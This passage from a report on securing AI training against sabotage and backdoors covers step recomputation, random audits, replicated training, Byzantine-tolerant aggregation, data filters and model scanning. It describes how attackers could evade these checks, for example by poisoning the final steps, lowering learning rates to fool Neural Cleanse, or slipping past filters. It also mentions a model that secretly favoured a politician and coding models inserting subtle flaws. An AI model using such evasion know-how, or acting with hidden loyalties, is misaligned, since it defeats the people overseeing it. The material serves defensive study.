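2. The auditor repeats the step for the model's last layers only and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.
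3. The auditor measures the distance between the resulting weights and the trainer's.
4. If the distance is larger than honest repeats produce, the auditor rejects the step.

Skipping the early layers cuts the computation to as little as 30% of a full step. Seddik and colleagues tested the method while fine-tuning four models with about 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion weights. In most of them, checking only the last layer was enough to detect a batch with 10% poisoned examples. For Llama 3.2 1B, that check worked only when 50% of the examples were poisoned, but including a few more layers lowered the threshold.

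These attacks were crude. With 25% of the batch poisoned, the Llama model refused 88% of requests that contained the trigger, but also 32% of those that didn't, which users would soon notice. One of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would make up about 0.005% of a K2 batch, and the experiments don't show whether the method could detect a change that small.

An auditor can save much more by checking only some steps. If it checks a random share f of them and recognises every corrupted step it checks, the chance that k corrupted steps all escape is

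(1 − f)ᵏ

| Corrupted steps | 1% of steps audited | 10% audited | 30% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% escape | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 44 | 64% | 1% | Almost none |
| 459 | 1% | Almost none | Almost none |

Sampling therefore works well against sustained sabotage. If tampering affected one in 20 of the K2 flagship's 450,000 steps, 90 random checks would miss it only 1% of the time and add about 0.02% to the cost of training. An attacker who needs to corrupt only one step will usually escape detection, even if the auditor checks 10% of the steps.

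Checking 10% of the five-week run on 100,000 chips would cost about $17 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $5 million if each check uses 30% of the compute of a training step. The developer's expected loss from sabotage was $19 million a year when the chance of an attack was 2%. A few hundred random checks are clearly worth paying for, but checking 10% of the run is harder to justify unless the developer is also worried about backdoors.

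The auditor should choose which steps to recompute only after the trainer has recorded its results. Otherwise, the attacker can behave honestly on the steps it expects the auditor to check. The auditor must also use clean software. Even then, recomputation shows only that the trainer followed the declared recipe. If the declared data contains poisoned documents, the auditor will get the same bad result and accept it.

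### Repeating the work at several providers

A customer that rents computing power to train a model may have no auditor it trusts. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the customer can use other cloud providers to check the training instead. One provider trains the whole model in short stretches. The customer picks some of these stretches at random, has the other providers repeat them, and compares how the resulting models behave. Honestly trained models behave similarly, so a provider whose model behaves differently is suspect.

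If training takes T steps and the customer repeats m stretches of k steps at n providers, then

chance of checking one tampered step = m × k / T

extra steps = m × k × (n − 1)

The statistical test needs about six honest providers. With eight providers in all, repeating a tenth of the training adds 70% to its cost, compared with 10% for a single trusted auditor.

Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments, each with eight honest servers and eight that planted different backdoors. The method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server as malicious. Most of the tests used image classifiers. Their preferred way of comparing behaviour works only for classifiers, and they know of no suitable measure for models that generate text. They also assume that the malicious providers don't cooperate with each other.

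They compare behaviour because an attacker could keep its weights close to the honest ones by training with a very low learning rate. This is also a reason for caution about PoTS, which compares weights, although honest results differ much less after one step than after thousands.

Another reason a leading developer would probably reject this method is that it would have to send its unfinished model to seven more companies, giving a thief seven more places to steal it. A second internal cluster with different administrators would provide some of the same independence at less risk.

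### Auditing 10% of steps while backdoors fade

Honest training can gradually weaken a backdoor. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) combined this effect with random audits. They simulated 100 trainers who took turns updating a small image model. Half were malicious and taught the model to misclassify pictures that contained a small patch.

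| Set-up | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single trainer | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| Half the trainers honest, no audits | 99.5% | 80.1% |
| Half the trainers honest, 10% of steps audited | 7.2% | 80.1% |

The audits added less than 3% to the computing time. They directly rejected only about 9% of malicious updates, although the simulated check caught 90% of the bad steps it examined. But each time an audit caught a trainer, the scheduler cut that trainer's weight in the random selection by a fifth. After five catches, the weight was about a third of its original value, so honest trainers did a growing share of the work.

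Their model also explains why honest training alone failed. If one malicious step fully restores a fading backdoor, removing it takes an unbroken run of h honest steps. The average wait for such a run is

(1 − qʰ) / ((1 − q) × qʰ)

where q is the chance that a step is honest. In the experiments, the backdoor survived up to 27 honest steps, so h is 28. If 90% of steps are honest, the wait is about 180 steps. If only half are, it is more than 500 million.

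The result depends on a trustworthy scheduler and on attackers who don't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps and leave no time for the backdoor to fade. An insider at an AI company may well know the schedule. If all the company's machines run the same corrupted code, no honest trainers can take over the work. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean post-training almost unchanged, so backdoors may not fade as easily in language models as they did in this small image model. The experiment makes random audits look promising for joint training, but it doesn't show that 10% is enough for a leading model.

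### When honest results don't match

Rounding differences between chips make it harder to compare results. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give the example

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip gives 0.0020 and its L40S gives 0.

The simplest solution is to repeat the step on the same type of chip with a fixed order of calculation, which slows the work. An auditor can instead ignore small differences in the results, but an attacker could then hide small changes among them.

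*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical results from different chips. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice. The results matched exactly on three types of Nvidia chip for models with 23 million and 117 million weights, but the trainer has to store many rounding decisions.

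They also describe how to settle a dispute. Both sides train the model and arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, so that one hash at the top covers them all. If the top hashes differ, the two sides search down the tree for the first checkpoint where they disagree. With the K2 flagship's roughly 1,800 checkpoints, this would take about 11 comparisons, and a judge would then have to repeat only the 250 steps before that checkpoint. However, the auditor must first repeat the whole run.

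*Hawkeye* removes the need for rounding records by imitating the trainer's chip. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips add and round, then reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The auditor needs to know only which chip the trainer used. Ordinary processors multiply large matrices much more slowly than these chips, so the method seems better suited to spot checks than to repeating long stretches of training.

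A mathematical proof that the trainer did the work correctly would remove the need to repeat it, but producing one is still far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs for a small image model. Checking is easiest for a developer inspecting its own cluster, since it can use identical chips. Exact matching is worthwhile because it would reveal even one swapped document.

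### Combining results from machines that may lie

Byzantine-tolerant rules for combining values from many machines limit what a few dishonest ones can do. Suppose five machines send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1,000 for one weight. Their average is about 201, but their median, the middle value, is 1.1. The trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan also need little extra computing, but Baruch and colleagues defeated all three by making small changes to the values that dishonest machines send.

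Giving several machines the same work makes such small changes easier to detect, because honest copies should agree. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a method in which the server divides each batch into pieces and gives each piece to several machines. With seven machines and three copies of each piece, there are 35 pieces, and every pair of machines shares five. The server flags any machine that disagrees with more machines than the maximum possible number of attackers. A variant designed for weaker attacks found all the attackers within about five rounds.

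To outvote q dishonest machines, a developer has to run every piece of the work on 2q + 1 machines. Guarding against even one dishonest machine therefore triples the computing, which would raise the cost of the $168 million run to $504 million. A developer that only wants to find faulty or compromised machines would do better to repeat a random sample of the work.

These rules suit joint training by organisations that distrust each other, because each organisation controls only its own machines and most of the organisations are probably honest. Konstantinidis and colleagues assume that fewer than half the machines are malicious and that the central server is reliable. Inside one company, however, all the machines usually run the same code. If an attacker changes that code, every machine makes the same error, so their results still agree. The attacker may also be able to change the rule that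 combines the results.

### Checking the data

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and how the developer's software processed it. After engineers discover a backdoor, the records help them find related documents and remove those documents before training again, though they don't prove that any document is harmless. Provenance records mostly require storage and careful record-keeping.

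Records are particularly important for machine-written text. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait, but only if both models have the same origin. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record which model wrote each sample, and to be especially careful with text from the model they are training.

Filters can remove harmful documents before training, but even a very accurate one may let through enough to plant a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs to supply 250,000 for 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

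Their calculation treats each document as having the same small chance of getting through. In practice, an attacker who finds one kind of text that the filter misses may need only 250 documents, while one who doesn't could submit millions and fail. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer that evades filters even when the defender knows what it targets. Stricter filters also remove useful text. Wrongly removing 1% of the K2 flagship's data would discard 151 billion tokens.

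Canary tests check whether the filter still works. The developer plants documents that the filter should remove and investigates if any get through. It could also plant useful documents that should survive, which might expose an engineer who secretly changed the software to throw away good data. This test takes little effort, but it works only if the people who can change the filter don't know which documents are canaries.

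### Checking the finished model

In black-box tests, testers send the model many requests and look for suspicious answers. Banerjee and Aarne think these tests are unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and the 2026 research model that secretly favoured one politician got past black-box audits. In white-box tests, testers examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, and can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. White-box tests need more expertise and computing power, and attackers can design backdoors to evade them.

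Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for image models, finds the smallest change to a picture that forces each possible answer. If one answer needs an unusually small change, the scanner flags a possible backdoor. Jia and colleagues found that an attacker could weaken this signal by using a lower learning rate for the poisoned pictures. At a hundredth of the normal rate, half of the backdoored models went undetected. The same search would be much harder on a language model, which can give far more possible answers than an image classifier.

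Banerjee and Aarne recommend running both kinds of test throughout training, because comparing checkpoints can show when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no single protective measure was enough, since attackers who know a defence can adapt to it. That still seems right, especially for backdoors, because checking software signatures doesn't detect poisoned data, and someone may have changed the code even if a scan finds nothing.

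A developer that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit what the model can do. Banerjee and Aarne suggest isolating the model from important systems, restricting it to narrow tasks, monitoring its actions, and having models from different developers check each other's work. These measures make the model slower and less useful. They should work quite well against an agent that suddenly runs an unusual command, but less well against a coding model that occasionally adds a subtle security flaw.
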